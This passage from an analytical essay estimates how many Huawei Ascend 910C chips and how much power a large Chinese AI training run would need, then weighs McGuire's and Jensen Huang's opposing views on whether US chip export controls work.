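The 780 TFLOP/s figure for the 910C comes from SemiAnalysis. Huawei's engineers give 376 TFLOP/s for each of its two dies, or 752 in total, and Xu's roadmap gives 800. Across these figures, the number of 910Cs the run would need varies only from 46,000 to 49,000. A source's definition of a chip matters more, because software can treat each die as a separate processor, and the run would need about 94,000 dies.

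Utilisation matters much more than the choice of specification.

| Utilisation | Ascend 910Cs needed |
|---|---|
| 52%, as for Pangu Ultra | 32,000 |
| 35% | 47,000 |
| 30%, as for Pangu Ultra MoE | 55,000 |
| 12%, as for CodeGeeX after tuning | 137,000 |

At 2022 efficiency, the run would use nearly a quarter of the 600,000 910Cs that Huawei planned to make in 2026. At 35% efficiency it would use 8%, so better software has reduced the share of production needed by as much as tripling production would.

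A run of this size would be competitive if the laboratory's methods were as good as those of the American leaders. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

The cluster would still be unusually large for China's domestic chips, with nearly six times as many processors as China Telecom used for Xing 4. The same run would take 17 months on 8,192 910Cs.

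A Huawei cluster would also need more electricity than an Nvidia cluster. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has 384 910Cs and a peak speed of 300 petaFLOP/s. SemiAnalysis estimates that it draws about 560 kilowatts, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 delivers 180 petaFLOP/s from 145 kilowatts. Huawei's system is faster because it has over five times as many chips, but it uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation. The run would need about 69 megawatts on Huawei's systems and 30 on Nvidia's. Over 90 days, the difference is 84 gigawatt-hours, or about $7 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A country with enough power stations could tolerate that extra expense to use weaker chips.

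A laboratory needs computing power for more than the final training run. Before that run, researchers have to test designs, data mixtures and training methods, and most tests never lead to a released model. The research group Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used most of its research and development computing power on experiments, not on final training runs. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

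Serving users also requires chips. Inference takes about a third as many operations per token as training, so once a model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it did in pretraining, inference has used as much computation as pretraining. Generating text also uses accelerators less efficiently than training does, so it needs more chips for the same number of operations.

China could plausibly gather 47,000 Ascend processors for one important project, but supplying several competing laboratories at once is far harder, since each has its own experiments and hundreds of millions of users.

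### The dispute over the controls

McGuire argues that the controls work because Huawei can't make enough chips to replace Nvidia's. The production estimates support his argument, as does the laboratories' unmet demand for chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Two years later, Shan and Patel still describe DeepSeek as a company that "cannot buy the compute it needs".

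Critics of this position can point to the 10²⁶ example. A state that directs its chips to a few developers can carry out some very large training runs, even with a small share of world production. Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips abroad. These are good arguments against the idea that controls can keep China from training a strong model, but China would still be short of chips for running experiments and serving users.

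Jensen Huang takes the opposite view to McGuire. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure and said they had motivated Chinese companies to develop their own technology. He has an interest in saying this because Nvidia loses sales to the controls, but later events fit part of his argument. In September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of the programs it uses to run its models efficiently. It is also helping Huawei shape future chips, according to two people cited in The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

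Sales figures are weaker evidence that Chinese processors can replace Nvidia's than they seem. Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Nvidia has shipped very little to China in 2026, so Huawei could outsell it without coming close to meeting demand. It is also hard to say how much of the switch American policy caused, since Beijing has kept Nvidia chips out too.

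An intermediate view is that Chinese laboratories train on Nvidia chips and use domestic ones for inference. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, describes Chinese chipmakers as successful in inference but struggling with the more complex work of training. DeepSeek divided its work this way after the failed attempt of 2025. The division makes technical sense because a small group of chips can serve a model, so a fault interrupts only the requests on that group, while one broken processor can stop a training run on thousands.

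Inference on Ascends has its own difficulties, though. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) reports that the features of the Ascend version of vLLM only partly match those of the Nvidia version, and that the gaps change from one release to the next. Meanwhile, training on Ascends has become more common, as Xing 4 shows, and Huawei has moved its next training chip ahead of the inference version. The division of work seems more transitional than permanent.

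DeepSeek V5 will be the best test of whether domestic processors can replace restricted ones. If DeepSeek pretrains a leading model entirely on Ascends, it will be hard to argue that domestic chips are suitable only for inference. If it returns to Nvidia again, that would suggest Huawei's success with Pangu depends on skills other laboratories still lack.

V5 won't settle the argument between McGuire and Huang, because one successful run is little evidence of total supply. The most useful evidence is how much domestic computing power China adds each year compared with the rest of the world, and what Chinese laboratories buy when both governments let them choose. So far, production estimates support McGuire on quantity, but Huang has the better case on direction, since more Chinese developers are doing the difficult work of moving to Ascend. Both can be right for several years, because a laboratory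 can learn to use a chip much faster than China can build the factories to mass-produce it.
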